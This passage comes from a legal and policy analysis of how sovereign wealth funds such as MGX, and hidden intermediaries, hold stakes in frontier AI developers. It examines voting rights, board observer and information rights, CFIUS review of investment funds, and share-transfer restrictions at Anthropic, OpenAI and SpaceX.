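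Such a case would still be difficult to win. The law protects a director's balancing decision if the director was informed and had no conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. A fund could also use the duty to complain that Anthropic was sacrificing too much profit for safety, or too much safety for profit. A state that sued to change the company's strategy would find it hard to keep calling its stake passive, and it would have to sue in an American court.

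SpaceX is a Texas corporation, so Delaware's rules do not apply to it. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies set a minimum stake, of up to 3 percent of the stock, that shareholders must own before they can sue on the company's behalf. If SpaceX set the minimum at 3 percent, few of its outside investors could bring such a case alone.

#### The decision to sell

The right to sell gives a shareholder some influence, because a large sale can lower the price and make it harder for the company to raise money. Anthropic sold or placed about 1.44 billion shares in November 2026. MGX's estimated stake of 320 million shares is more than a fifth of that, and selling it all at once would probably lower the price.

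But MGX would bear much of the cost, since a $10 fall in the share price would cut the value of its estimated stake by $3.2 billion. Investors who buy before an IPO also commonly agree not to sell for several months after it, which would delay any threat to sell. The threat is most credible from a fund that already wants to leave, and such a fund has little reason to care what the company does next.

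The right to sell is weaker in a private company because the seller has to find a buyer and may need the company's approval. Anthropic's founders could reject buyers for FTX's shares in 2024. A sovereign fund invested in OpenAI will therefore probably find it more useful to decline the next funding round than to threaten to sell its stake.

### Gilson and Milhaupt's proposal to suspend state votes

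Anthropic's Class N resembles a proposal from an earlier wave of state investment. In *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Corporate Governance* (*Stanford Law Review*, March 2008), the American law professors Gilson and Milhaupt proposed that a share should lose its vote when a sovereign fund acquires it and regain it when the fund sells the share to an owner that no government controls.

At the time, sovereign funds were putting billions of dollars into Wall Street firms such as Citigroup and Merrill Lynch, and some politicians wanted to restrict them. American law did not yet cover large stakes that fell short of control. Suspending the funds' votes was meant to make harsher restrictions unnecessary, because those might drive away useful capital.

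The most common recommendation was to make sovereign funds publish their holdings and strategies. Gilson and Milhaupt argued that this missed the main concern, that a state might invest for strategic reasons. A list of holdings doesn't show what a government will later ask of a company.

Suspending a fund's votes while it owns the shares avoids the need to discover its motives, because the rule prevents a fund from using the votes to influence the company but takes little from a fund that wants only a return. Suppose that investors will pay $100 for a voting share and $97 for the same share without a vote. A fund that wants only a return can buy the voting share for $100, collect any dividends while its vote is suspended, and sell the share to a private investor for the full voting price. If the vote were permanently removed, the fund could sell the share for only $97.

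Anthropic's Class N stock follows the same pattern as Gilson and Milhaupt's 2008 proposal, since its holder has no vote but can sell to someone who will have one. The important difference is whom each rule covers. Gilson and Milhaupt's would deny votes on any share bought by a government-controlled shareholder, while Anthropic's applies to whoever holds Class N. Those holders have mostly been American technology companies, and MGX can vote the shares it bought in the IPO. Under the 2008 proposal, MGX would lose those votes, while Amazon would keep its votes if it bought Class A shares.

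The 2008 proposal is also stricter about sales, because it would not restore the vote when one sovereign fund sold to another. In the hypothetical sale from MGX to QIA above, the shares would remain non-voting.

#### Replies to the proposal

One objection to suspending sovereign funds' votes is that the funds hardly use them. Rose, in *Sovereign Investing and Corporate Governance*, finds them almost entirely disengaged from the governance of American companies, except for Norway's fund. He attributes this partly to political and regulatory pressure, and asks how such large shareholders can look after their investments. If he is right, suspension would remove little actual influence but make the funds' disengagement permanent, and a company's managers benefit when large shareholders never challenge them. Norway's fund would lose the most, because it is unusual among sovereign investors in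 taking part openly.

Supporters could answer that an unused vote still matters, because a state may stay quiet for years and then vote during a diplomatic crisis. They could add that a rule protecting against this is worth the small burden it places on passive funds. This argument seems right for an ordinary company with scattered shareholders, where a 4 percent block could decide a close election.

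This proposal is much less persuasive at Anthropic or SpaceX. Suspending MGX's votes at Anthropic would remove less than 2 percent of the general vote, by the estimate above, and leave the founders' majority as secure as before. The proposal would have more effect if the founders deadlocked or their share lapsed, so it could be a useful safeguard. It would not affect a fund's access to executives or the company's hope of raising more money from the fund, since neither depends on a vote.

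*Riding the Tiger of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Tibi and Al Mugharbil, 2021) emphasises that the shareholder behind these funds is the state itself, and argues for a middle way between openness and restriction. Gilson and Milhaupt wanted something close to this, and the disagreement is largely about whether removing votes is mild enough to count as a middle way.

Politics has changed more than the legal argument. Milhaupt (2025) now writes that many assumptions behind the post-Cold War economic order have failed. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How the Return of the Shareholder State Affects Corporate Governance*, governments everywhere are becoming strategic shareholders, and Washington's industrial policy is part of the trend. The United States has taken a golden share in U.S. Steel, so it would now struggle to present a ban on foreign state votes as a neutral principle. The Gulf governments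 could respond to such a ban by limiting American funds in their own countries.

Lawmakers would also have to define "state investor." MGX manages outsiders' money alongside Abu Dhabi's, and Saudi Arabia's stake in xAI went through Humain, which runs its own business. A state could keep its votes by buying through a partly private company if the rule covered only funds that a government owned outright, but covering every fund with some state money could take votes away from American venture firms that have a single Gulf investor.

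## Board seats, observers and access to information

A fund whose votes don't affect decisions at Anthropic or SpaceX can still learn a lot about the company. How much depends on whether it has a director, a board observer or only the contractual rights of a large investor. When MGX co-led Anthropic's Series G round in February 2026, EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic* reported that it was unclear whether MGX's AI investments came with board seats. No sovereign fund is publicly known to have a director or observer at Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI.

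### What a director, an observer and an investor see

Delaware law lets directors examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, so managers have little ground for withholding technical papers from them. Directors owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and the company could sue a director who passed training methods to a foreign ministry. Sharing information with the fund that nominated the director is less clearly wrong. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), a Delaware court held that a shareholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director who represents it on the board.

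An observer gets nearly the same papers as a director. Under the NVCA model agreement, the company can withhold material or exclude the observer from part of a meeting to protect legal privilege or trade secrets, to prevent competitive harm, or because the observer has a conflict of interest. The company has to make that choice before each meeting, and it may be hard. For example, if the directors are deciding whether to release a new model, the test results and the commercial case are probably in the same paper.

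A large investor with neither a director nor an observer receives the budget after the board approves it, but does not hear the board debate it.

| | Director | Observer | Large investor under the NVCA model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote on the board | Yes | No | No |
| Board papers | All | All that the company does not withhold | Only the approved budget |
| Technical secrets | Generally yes | Company may withhold | Company may withhold |
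| Main duty to the company | Care and loyalty | Confidentiality, by contract | Confidentiality, by contract |
| Enough for CFIUS to review a stake in a TID US business | Yes | Yes | No, if the information is only financial |

The rule is practical to apply because an observer seat counts regardless of what the observer hears. A contract shows who has a seat, but nobody outside the room can check what an observer heard or suggested to the directors during a break.

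### What the standard agreement delivers

The NVCA model gives most of its information rights to "Major Investors" and advises setting the shareholding threshold high enough to avoid a heavy burden on the company. An investor can count its affiliates' shares towards the threshold, so two Abu Dhabi companies under common control might qualify together even if neither would alone. A fund that co-leads a round worth tens of billions of dollars would almost certainly qualify by itself, though a side letter could remove its information rights.

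Besides quarterly and annual accounts, the company sends investors a quarterly count of all its shares and options, from which they can work out their exact percentages. It also sends an annual budget with a business plan and month-by-month forecasts of income and cash. One optional clause adds monthly accounts within 30 days, and another requires the company to explain any material difference between the budget and the actual results.

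The right to visit the company and question its officers is limited. The company can refuse to disclose anything it reasonably and in good faith considers a trade secret or confidential, which at an AI developer could cover most of what a visitor would want to know. It also does not have to create new material to answer a question. The accounts and the budget have no such exception, so a company that signed the model agreement unchanged could not withhold its computing budget from a Major Investor by calling it a trade secret.

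The company could withhold the budget from a competitor if the parties include another optional clause. But the model agreement's definition of a competitor excludes financial investment firms that own less than 20 percent of a rival and cannot appoint any of its directors. On the known figures, MGX would fall within that exception even though it owns shares in three rival developers. Humain, which runs its own AI business, probably would not.

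The company may stop sending information 30 to 60 days before it expects to file for a listing, if securities rules require it. The investor's information rights end at the IPO, but its duty of confidentiality continues, so a fund that saw private forecasts in 2025 would still have to keep them secret after the listing.

Rijo lists Anthropic's investors' rights agreement among the public exhibits, and the agreement could differ from the model on any of these points. OpenAI's contracts are harder to check because financing documents other than the charter typically stay confidential, according to Legal 500's *Country Comparative Guides 2026 United States* (2026).

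### The clause that denies CFIUS-triggering rights

Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025) describes the NVCA model documents as the usual benchmark for American venture deals, so many side letters probably start from their optional CFIUS clause. The clause refers to "DPA Triggering Rights", named after the Defense Production Act, which contains the CFIUS statute. These rights are control of the company and the three rights that create a covered investment: access to technical information, a board or observer seat, and involvement in sensitive decisions.

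NVCA's companion *Right of First Refusal and Co-Sale Agreement* (April 2026) has the same four categories, with only small differences in wording.

The clause bars the company from giving a foreign investor any of these rights, and bars the investor from acquiring them or more than 10 percent of the votes. Both bans have an exception for board approval (one applies "unless otherwise approved by the Board of Directors"), so the company's own directors can lift them without CFIUS's consent, although the parties might then have to file. The clause therefore protects a company from triggering a review by accident, but its board can still choose to give an investor an observer seat.

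A company can become more sensitive after a foreign fund has invested. Crowell & Moring's *Venture Capital Financing Update*, written after the NVCA's 2020 revisions, advised foreign investors and the companies they fund to reconsider CFIUS as the business matures. If the government reclassifies a product as critical technology, the current NVCA model has optional clauses under which the company can notify its foreign investors, sign a side letter that limits their rights, or remove any triggering rights they already have. When Commerce restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, a developer with one of these clauses might have had to act on it, even though the restriction ended 18 days later.

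The CFIUS clause expires at the IPO, as do the rights it protects against. A separate clause that denies foreign investors technical information is not on the model's list of terms that expire. Both clauses use CFIUS's definition of technical information, which may not cover training methods.

The drafters suggest a simpler solution in a footnote, which is to state that the foreign investor will receive only financial information about the company's performance. That wording would exclude training methods whether or not they meet the CFIUS definition. The company's staff also wouldn't have to decide what counts as technical each time the fund requests information. This version would better suit a developer that wants to keep a state investor passive.

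### Five kinds of information

Even limiting a foreign fund to financial information leaves some difficult cases. The table shows how the NVCA model and CFIUS's rules apply to five things a fund might want to know about a frontier developer.

| Information | Does the model agreement deliver it? | Is it technical information under CFIUS's rules? | Is it public after a listing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Yes, quarterly | No | Yes |
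| Computing budget | Yes, in the annual budget | Probably not | Partly |
| Training schedule | Only if it is in the business plan | Probably not | Rarely |
| Evaluation results | No | Possibly, if detailed and the model is a critical technology | Selected results |
| Model weights | No | Only if the model is a critical technology | No |

Revenue is useful to an investor and of little use to a rival state.

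A computing budget is also financial information, but it can reveal technical plans. Suppose a developer's budget shows monthly spending on computing rising from $2 billion to $5 billion in March. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, or about $2,190 a month, the extra $3 billion would pay for roughly 1.4 million more chips. An analyst could infer that the developer planned to start a very large training run, or expected a surge in customers, that month. Even a rough estimate like this would be useful to a foreign government tracking the race between developers.

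The training schedule directly states when a new model will finish training. It probably falls outside CFIUS's definition, because a statement like "the new model finishes training in June" is much like the prototype notice in Treasury's example.

Evaluation results, which measure what a model can do, range from harmless to dangerous. A fund can use an overall score to judge whether the product is competitive. A full report on an unreleased model's hacking ability, or a report on its safeguards, would interest an intelligence service more than an investor, because the first might show which kinds of computer system the model can break into and the second might show how to get around the safeguards.

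The weights would matter most to a rival state. With a copy, it could run the model without paying to train it, remove the safeguards and use it in secret. The state would still need enough chips, and the copy would fall behind as newer models appeared. For a state that already trains large models, the developer's methods might be worth more in the long run, because it could reuse them in later models.

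Ordinary shareholder agreements do not give investors access to model weights, so a fund would need a separate contract, an insider or theft to get them. The computing budget is the information a fund is most likely to receive lawfully. It is less valuable than the weights, but the fund has a right to see it every year.

### Foreign investors in Musk's Twitter

When Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, foreign investors received information rights because of how much they invested. Brookings' *The national security grounds for investigating Musk’s Twitter acquisition* lists $7.1 billion in commitments from outside shareholders, 48 percent of it from American investors. The rest included $1.9 billion from the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal's holding company, $500 million from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance and $375 million from a subsidiary of QIA.

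The Washington Post, citing unnamed people familiar with the terms, reported that large investors in Twitter had confidential agreements setting out their access to information about its finances "and potentially its users". Investors who had put in at least $250 million had priority, according to the story, which the Press Herald reprinted. The Saudi, Qatari and Binance stakes were all above that amount, so they would have qualified for priority unless their own contracts made an exception.

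Senator Chris Murphy (2022) asked CFIUS to review Musk's Twitter deal, although he put the Saudi and Qatari stakes together at only about 5 percent of the company. CFIUS had no power over Musk's own purchase because he is an American citizen. The committee could still examine his foreign co-investors and order changes to their role, according to experts cited in *U.S. Exploring Whether It Has Authority to Review Musk’s Twitter Deal* (Stein, Menn and Siddiqui, 2022).

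An observer seat would give CFIUS jurisdiction, as Sarah Bauerle Danzman, a former staff member of the committee, told the Post. She said the same of access to nonpublic information beyond an ordinary shareholder's, but the rule on information covers only technical information, which excludes financial accounts and users' data. To claim jurisdiction based on access to users' data, CFIUS would probably have had to argue that a right to receive the data involved the investors in decisions about releasing it.

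Officials asked for details of the private agreements, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the website techyes (2022). In the same week, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said she saw "no basis" for investigating the purchase. The Atlantic Council expected that if CFIUS acted, it would bar foreign investors from Twitter's underlying data but still let them receive financial information. No such order became public.

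xAI bought Twitter, by then renamed X, in March 2025. Investors who had kept their Twitter shares became shareholders in a frontier AI developer without having chosen to invest in one.

### Investors who also back rivals

MGX could in principle receive confidential budgets from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the same time. OpenAI faced a similar conflict when Reid Hoffman, an early investor, started a competing AI company called Inflection. By October 2022, OpenAI's leaders were considering whether to prohibit investors from backing rivals, according to messages quoted by techyes.

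Musk later claimed in a lawsuit that OpenAI had told its investors not to fund xAI. *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'* (Foretek, 2025) reported that Altman denied this in a sworn declaration. According to other press accounts, Altman described a narrower limit, under which investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information would lose it if they made a "non-passive" investment in a competitor.

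The sovereign fund MGX can therefore keep its access to OpenAI's information if its stakes in Anthropic and xAI count as passive. Passive status, which is supposed to limit what MGX learns from those two companies, would also let it keep learning from OpenAI. OpenAI's definition of "passive" in these contracts is not public, so it is uncertain whether MGX, a co-lead of Anthropic's Series G round, would qualify.

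The NVCA model is similarly relaxed and expressly allows professional investment funds to back a company's competitors, as long as they keep the company's information confidential. They may use that information only to manage their investment in the company that supplied it, so MGX would breach the model's terms if it used OpenAI's budget to decide what to pay for Anthropic's shares. Such a breach would be very hard to prove, especially if the same people managed both investments. A fund could reduce the risk by assigning a separate team to each developer, but none has publicly said it does.

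### What cloud partners learned

The best public evidence of technical information passing from frontier developers to their shareholders concerns American companies. In January 2025, staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, found that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic gave the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information that others might not be able to get.

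That information included data about the models, development methods, confidential chip designs, and customer and revenue numbers, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC Report on AI Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement*. The cloud companies could use it to build competing products. Ferguson (2025) disagreed with part of the FTC's report in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, and a second commissioner joined him.

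Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic in early 2025 but had no votes, board seats or board observers, according to court disclosures cited in Allocations' *Anthropic S-1 Cap Table*. By the usual tests of shareholder rights, it was a passive investor. But Google also supplied Anthropic with computing, and a supplier has to know what its customer plans to run. Denying a shareholder technical access in the shareholder agreement does not prevent it from getting secrets through another contract. The FTC's summary does not show which partner learned which secrets, so it does not establish that Google saw everything it lists.

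None of the sovereign funds is known to have a contract like this with a developer, although companies linked to them may gain access as data-centre partners.

### What a listing changes

When a company lists, an investor loses its private access to the budget but gets better accounts. Anthropic registered as a "non-accelerated filer", the category with the longest deadlines, which normally gives it 90 days to publish its annual report, compared with the 180 days the NVCA model allows a private company. The report is also released to everyone at the same time, so MGX learns no more from it than a rival government that owns no shares.

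Much of Anthropic's computing budget is now public for this reason. Zinner reports that its final prospectus shows about $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The redacted chip prices would help readers estimate how much computing power this money buys. Anthropic also withheld the amounts of capacity that unlock Amazon's funding, according to Rijo.

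Regulation FD ("fair disclosure"), a securities rule, limits what executives can tell favoured shareholders. If a senior company official gives important unpublished information to a shareholder who might trade on it, the company must also publish it, at the same time if the disclosure was deliberate and promptly if it was a mistake.

The rule exempts disclosures to people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential, so a listed developer could still brief a sovereign fund privately before asking it for more money. The fund could not lawfully trade on what it heard, which is one reason large investors often prefer not to receive such briefings.

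The listing also restores the right under Delaware law to inspect company records, which private investors commonly waive. Under the NVCA model, the waiver lasts only until the IPO. Afterwards, a shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement, can ask for records including board minutes. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, and the company can insist on confidentiality. A sovereign fund that used the right would also attract attention, which most such funds seem keen to avoid.

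### Informal contact

Much of what investors know comes from conversation. GIC had dinner with Anthropic's finance chief before it owned any shares in the company. Investors with formal rights also have meetings with executives that those rights don't require, and companies have reasons to encourage this. When Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI in July 2024, OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with important partners and investors instead.

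The contract partly covers these conversations. The NVCA confidentiality clause applies to anything confidential the investor gets from the company, including over dinner, and the ban on giving foreign investors technical information applies however the company provides it. The difficulty is that these conversations may go unrecorded. Board minutes show when an observer left the room, but there may be no note of what a chief executive told a fund's chair on the phone. Even with a note, CFIUS would have to connect the conversation to the investment.

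Regulation FD covers only information that matters to the share price, and only if it comes from senior officials or staff who regularly deal with investors. It probably wouldn't cover an engineer who explained a training technique to a fund's technical adviser. The engineer's employment contract would almost certainly forbid the conversation, but the company could enforce the contract only if it found out.

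## Funds and intermediaries between the state and the shares

Contract terms that make a stake passive bind the investor that signs them. That investor may be a fund with investors of its own, and the developer may not know who they are. Some terms still work in that case. For example, a fund without a board seat cannot give one to its investors. But a clause that restricts only foreign investors fails if a foreign state buys through a fund that everyone believes is American.

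### From a state to a share register

Large investment funds are usually limited partnerships. A general partner runs the fund and decides what to buy, often with the help of a management company. The limited partners supply most of the money and leave those decisions to the general partner. The fund may set up a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a company or smaller fund that holds a single investment. In that case, the developer's share register lists the SPV as the shareholder.

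Suppose a Gulf state puts $1 billion into a $5 billion American venture fund that owns 1 percent of a developer. The state has a fifth of the fund, which gives it a claim on about 0.2 percent of the developer before fees. The developer's share register lists only the fund or its special-purpose vehicle.

Even a direct purchase can be hard to trace to a state from the buyer's name alone. When FTX sold Anthropic shares in 2024, court papers named the largest buyer as ATIC Third International Investment. Press reports at the time identified it as part of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund that helped found MGX.

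In a rule on investment advisers, reposted on regalert.today, the US Treasury warns that foreign states, most notably China and Russia, use private funds to gain access to sensitive technology through early-stage companies.

An intermediary can also protect the developer. If an independent manager makes all the decisions and doesn't share what it learns, the state providing the money has no contact with the developer. But if the state controls the manager, the fund only hides the state's identity. CFIUS's rules are meant to distinguish these cases.

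### The CFIUS rule for investment funds

A foreign investor can put money into an American-run fund that buys shares in a TID US business, and can even sit on the fund's advisory committee, without making a covered investment. These committees usually consist of large limited partners, who advise the manager and deal with its conflicts of interest. Section 800.307, reproduced in eCFR's *Specific clarification for investment funds*, sets six conditions:

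1. A general partner, managing member or equivalent has exclusive management of the fund.
2. That manager is not a foreign person.
3. The committee cannot approve, block or otherwise control the fund's investment decisions, or the manager's decisions about companies in which the fund has invested.
4. The foreign investor cannot otherwise control the fund. It has no power over those same decisions, and it cannot on its own select the manager, dismiss it, prevent its dismissal or set its pay.
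5. The foreign investor does not get material nonpublic technical information through the committee.
6. The investment gives the foreign investor none of the rights that create a covered investment.

The sixth condition means the rule exempts less than it appears to, because an investor with none of those rights would not have made a covered investment anyway. The rule mainly confirms that a seat on a fund's committee does not count as one of those rights.

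The fourth condition bars an investor from dismissing the manager on its own, but not from joining others to do so. Suppose three Gulf funds each own a quarter of an American fund whose limited partners can remove the manager with 75 percent of the vote. None has that power alone, but CFIUS might consider whether they have a formal or informal arrangement to act together, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Is Your U.S.-Sponsored Private Equity Fund a Foreign Person for CFIUS Purposes* (2021).

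The rule also allows the committee to waive some of the fund's own restrictions. For example, a fund that can invest at most 15 percent of its money in any one company might ask the committee for permission to put 25 percent into an AI developer. Granting that permission is close to making an investment decision, but CFIUS can treat it as control only in "extraordinary circumstances", which the rule does not define.

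Meeting the six conditions exempts an investor only from the covered-investment test. If a foreign limited partner controls the fund, CFIUS can treat the fund itself as a foreign person, and each of the fund's purchases then faces the same tests as a direct foreign purchase. Skadden (2018) noted that CFIUS was disregarding the American addresses of "captive" funds with controlling foreign owners even before Congress widened CFIUS's powers.

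None of the conditions covers the influence an investor gains when a fund manager hopes to raise more money from it. A limited partner that supplied 40 percent of an American firm's last fund can influence the firm by hinting that it may not join the next one, even if it sits on no committee. That would give it leverage over a shareholder of the developer, which is weaker than leverage over the developer itself but much harder to detect.

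### What CFIUS can ask about a fund's investors

Until about 2023, CFIUS often accepted a summary of a fund's investors, at least from well-known managers in allied countries. According to Covington, it might not ask for details of a limited partner whose indirect interest in the American business was below 5 percent. At Anthropic's IPO price, a 5 percent interest was worth about $55 billion, so almost any investor in a frontier developer could have stayed anonymous under that threshold.

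Treasury stated in May 2023 that CFIUS may ask about every foreign investor in a deal, direct or indirect. According to Covington, the committee may want:

- each limited partner's identity and its share of the fund's money
- where it is organised and does business
- whether a foreign government owns or controls it
- all its side letters, and the fund's governing documents

A fund manager cannot cite a confidentiality promise to refuse to answer questions about its investors. Once a review has begun, the parties have only three days to answer, or two if they used the shorter form of filing, so Covington advises managers to warn their investors beforehand.

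These powers matter most when CFIUS already has a case, and a fund that buys a passive stake usually files nothing.

### MGX and the money behind it

MGX shows how long the chain from a state to a developer can be.

| Step | Who | Role |
|---|---|---|
| State | Government of Abu Dhabi | Owns Mubadala |
| Founders | Mubadala and G42 | Own MGX through holding companies |
| Manager | MGX Fund Management Limited | Chooses and manages investments |
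| Funds | MGX Fund I, MGX I Co-Investment | Hold the investors' money |
| Developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX (for xAI) | Issue the shares |

Executives from both of MGX's founders sit on its board, and its first chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, came from Mubadala's direct-investment business, according to Semafor's *The playbook Abu Dhabi's MGX uses to get exclusive investment opportunities*.

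The holding companies are less well documented. Ithildin's *MGX Fund Management Limited* summarises a form that MGX filed with American securities regulators in July 2025. Ithildin is a speculative website hostile to MGX, but the ownership chain it describes fits what MGX has announced about its founders. The form reports ownership in bands, and the summary lists each founder's holding company as owning 50 to 75 percent of MGX's parent. Both can fall in that band only if each owns exactly half. Neither founder could then outvote the other, although Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX.

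#### The outside investors

On 1 July 2026 MGX announced that its first fund had raised $49 billion, against a target of $45 billion. It did not name the backers but described them as an "elite and diverse group" of institutional and private investors from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe (The National, *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund*, 2026). They include other sovereign funds from the region and pension funds from around the world, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Dina (*MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*, 2026).

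Another government may therefore have an interest in Anthropic through MGX without appearing on Anthropic's register. If a neighbouring state put $5 billion into the fund, it would have a claim on about a tenth of the fund's assets. If the fund holds all of MGX's Anthropic shares, and MGX has the 2.4 percent estimated earlier, the state's share would be about 0.25 percent of Anthropic, worth some $2.7 billion at the IPO price.

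Outside money may also make MGX behave more like an ordinary investor. A pension fund that joined for the returns would object if MGX sacrificed them to do Abu Dhabi a political favour, and might not invest again. This discourages MGX from wasting money but does little to stop it from passing information to a government, because the pension fund would lose no money and would probably never find out.

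MGX's investors cannot rely on CFIUS's rule because the fund has a foreign manager and so fails the rule's second condition. The entry *MGX Fund I LP* in the public register of Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial centre, names MGX Fund Management Limited as the fund's manager and gives its domicile as Abu Dhabi. Having American investors and an MGX office in New York does not make the fund American under the rule.

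It is not publicly known which vehicle holds MGX's shares in each developer. The same manager runs a second partnership, listed in ADGM's *MGX I CO-INVESTMENT LP*. Co-investment funds usually let chosen investors put extra money into particular deals, so MGX's stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI could have different investors behind them. A careful developer would write its restrictions to cover MGX's affiliates and investors as well as the vehicle that signs the agreement.

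#### G42's ties to China

G42's past ties to China are one reason a developer might want to look beyond its immediate investor. G42 used equipment from Huawei, worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI on Covid-19 testing, and invested in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, who also sits on MGX's board, said G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Two months later G42 said its investment arm had sold its Chinese holdings.

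The evidence for this exit comes largely from G42 itself. The security agreement that accompanied Microsoft's 2024 investment makes the claim more credible, because G42 now has obligations to the US government and an American shareholder with a reason to check. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, also joined G42's board. But the agreement is confidential, so outsiders cannot see what it requires or who inspects G42's compliance. Selling stock and replacing equipment also do not show what G42's staff and former partners still share with each other.

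In January 2026, with the US government's approval, MGX took a stake in the joint venture that keeps TikTok running in the United States. ByteDance kept a minority stake in the venture, so the government evidently does not treat every connection with a Chinese company as disqualifying.

### Hidden investors in SpaceX

SpaceX provides the best evidence of foreign money reaching a company through an American intermediary. *Before SpaceX IPO, Investors in China Secretly Acquired Stakes* (Elliott and Kaplan, 2026) uses an investor list that the reporters' newsroom, ProPublica, obtained from a Delaware court case. The list gave addresses in Russia, Hong Kong or mainland China for at least twelve investors, all of whom had bought in through an American firm called Tomales Bay Capital. They each invested between $800,000 and $40 million from 2018 to 2021, years before SpaceX acquired xAI. Any who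 kept their interests now indirectly own part of a frontier developer.

Tomales Bay bought SpaceX shares, put them into funds and charged investors a fee to join. In 2020, an entity belonging to David Su, co-founder of the Beijing venture firm MPCi, put $15 million into one of the funds. According to ProPublica (2026), MPCi has backed some of SpaceX's Chinese competitors, and the US government has sanctioned two satellite companies that MPCi invested in.

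Funds affiliated with the investment firm Bracket Capital invested about $48 million in SpaceX between 2017 and 2020. According to an email to SpaceX's finance chief, Bracket had money from the Qatari royal family, but the records do not show whether it invested in SpaceX for the family or for another client. For some entries, it is not public whose money was invested. One such investor was a Delaware company named HAL9001 Partners Fund I, which put in roughly $10 million.

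#### What the investors learned

The list is good evidence of who invested, but it reveals little about what they received in return. ProPublica found no evidence that Su did anything improper, and MPCi said he had received no nonpublic information about SpaceX and was a Singapore citizen living in Singapore. Tomales Bay's lawyer said its investors were passive limited partners who received only their fund's accounts, including quarterly valuations. He added that most or all were not citizens of China, Russia or any other adversary, regardless of their mailing addresses. The investors ProPublica could place in China or Russia appeared to be wealthy businesspeople or their children, not state funds.

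If the lawyer's description is right, Tomales Bay's funds could have met CFIUS's conditions, because an American manager ran them and the foreign partners only received accounts. Some of the purchases may also have predated the covered-investment test, which began as a pilot programme in November 2018, according to the Treasury Department.

In 2021, however, the head of Tomales Bay, Iqbaljit Kahlon, told a Shanghai company that investing with him would bring quarterly updates on SpaceX's business, visits to SpaceX and a chance to interview its finance chief. The company sent him $50 million, but SpaceX had the deal cancelled after the plan became public, ProPublica reported in 2025. The offer shows that an intermediary thought it could sell such access, but not that any investor received it or that the updates would have included technical information.

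The records also don't show anyone using a stake to influence SpaceX. The largest investment, $40 million, would have bought about 0.12 percent of the company at its 2019 valuation of $33.3 billion. Kahlon, however, was close to SpaceX's leaders and sometimes involved in its operations, so the main risk was that he would pass on what he knew.

#### What SpaceX knew

SpaceX knew that some of its money came from China. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, testified that it had no formal policy on investors from adversary countries, but that he asked fund managers to avoid them because having such owners could make government contracts harder to win. Kahlon testified that SpaceX found Chinese investors acceptable if they came through offshore vehicles, typically in the British Virgin Islands, the Cayman Islands or Hong Kong (quoted in Kaplan and Elliott, 2025, *How Elon Musk's SpaceX Secretly Allows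 Investment From China*). He also said that some Chinese investors were on SpaceX's own shareholder list, without an intermediary.

If Kahlon's account is accurate, the intermediaries did the opposite of what a passive structure is supposed to do. Routing money through the Cayman Islands changes the name in the company's records but not the person who holds the interest, and it makes that person harder for officials to find. By its IPO in June 2026, SpaceX had become stricter and barred investors in China and Hong Kong from buying shares in the offering. Those who had bought through funds years earlier could still profit from it.

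### Bans on unauthorised vehicles

Anthropic and OpenAI have been stricter than SpaceX. Before its listing, Anthropic (2026) warned that any sale of its stock without board approval was "void" under its bylaws, and that it did not allow SPVs to acquire its shares. If an SPV bought shares from an employee anyway, Anthropic would not record the sale, and the SPV would have no voting, information or other shareholder rights. OpenAI (2025) requires its written consent for any direct or indirect transfer, including a pledge of shares as security for a loan, and warned that a breach could invalidate the shares.

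These rules let a developer decide who becomes a shareholder, but they work less well against contracts that don't change the share register. In a forward contract, for example, an employee stays on the register as the owner of 10,000 shares but promises to hand them over, or pay the buyer what they are worth, after the company lists. Some SPVs hold agreements like this instead of shares, and Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) describes these agreements as nearly impossible for companies to police. OpenAI conceded that not every offer of indirect exposure to its shares was a problem, which makes it harder for a buyer to tell a permitted offer from a forbidden one.

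Under Delaware law, a transfer restriction adopted after shares are issued generally binds existing holders only if they agree to it or vote for it. An early investor who did neither might be free to sell to an SPV despite the current bylaws.

Enforcement also carries risks for the company. In May 2026 Anthropic named eight platforms it considered unauthorised, according to Quartz (2026). Two of them, Hiive and Forge, told Axios they handled only sales the company had approved. By August only one of the eight, Unicorns Exchange, remained on Anthropic's list, though Anthropic said removal did not mean it approved of a firm's vehicles. Axios had expected little enforcement, because lawsuits against small buyers could have delayed the IPO.

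An unauthorised vehicle is a poor way for a state to gain influence over a company. It gives the state exposure to the share price but no vote, no access to the company's accounts and no meetings with executives. A forward contract with an employee is more worrying because it creates a private financial tie between the buyer and someone who may know how the models work. No such contract involving a foreign state is publicly known.

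The bans also leave a gap for large funds. A developer's board approves the direct investor, which may be a fund with dozens of limited partners. Anthropic turned away small SPVs because it could not tell who was behind them, or did not want them as shareholders, yet it sold shares to MGX, whose outside investors are not publicly named. It may have asked MGX for their names privately. A developer could require a fund to identify every investor above a certain size and report any changes, much as CFIUS does during a review.

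Since its listing, Anthropic can no longer choose who buys its traded shares, because a board cannot approve each sale on a stock exchange. The share register mostly lists nominees that hold shares for brokers' customers. OpenAI can still refuse a buyer it does not know while it remains private.

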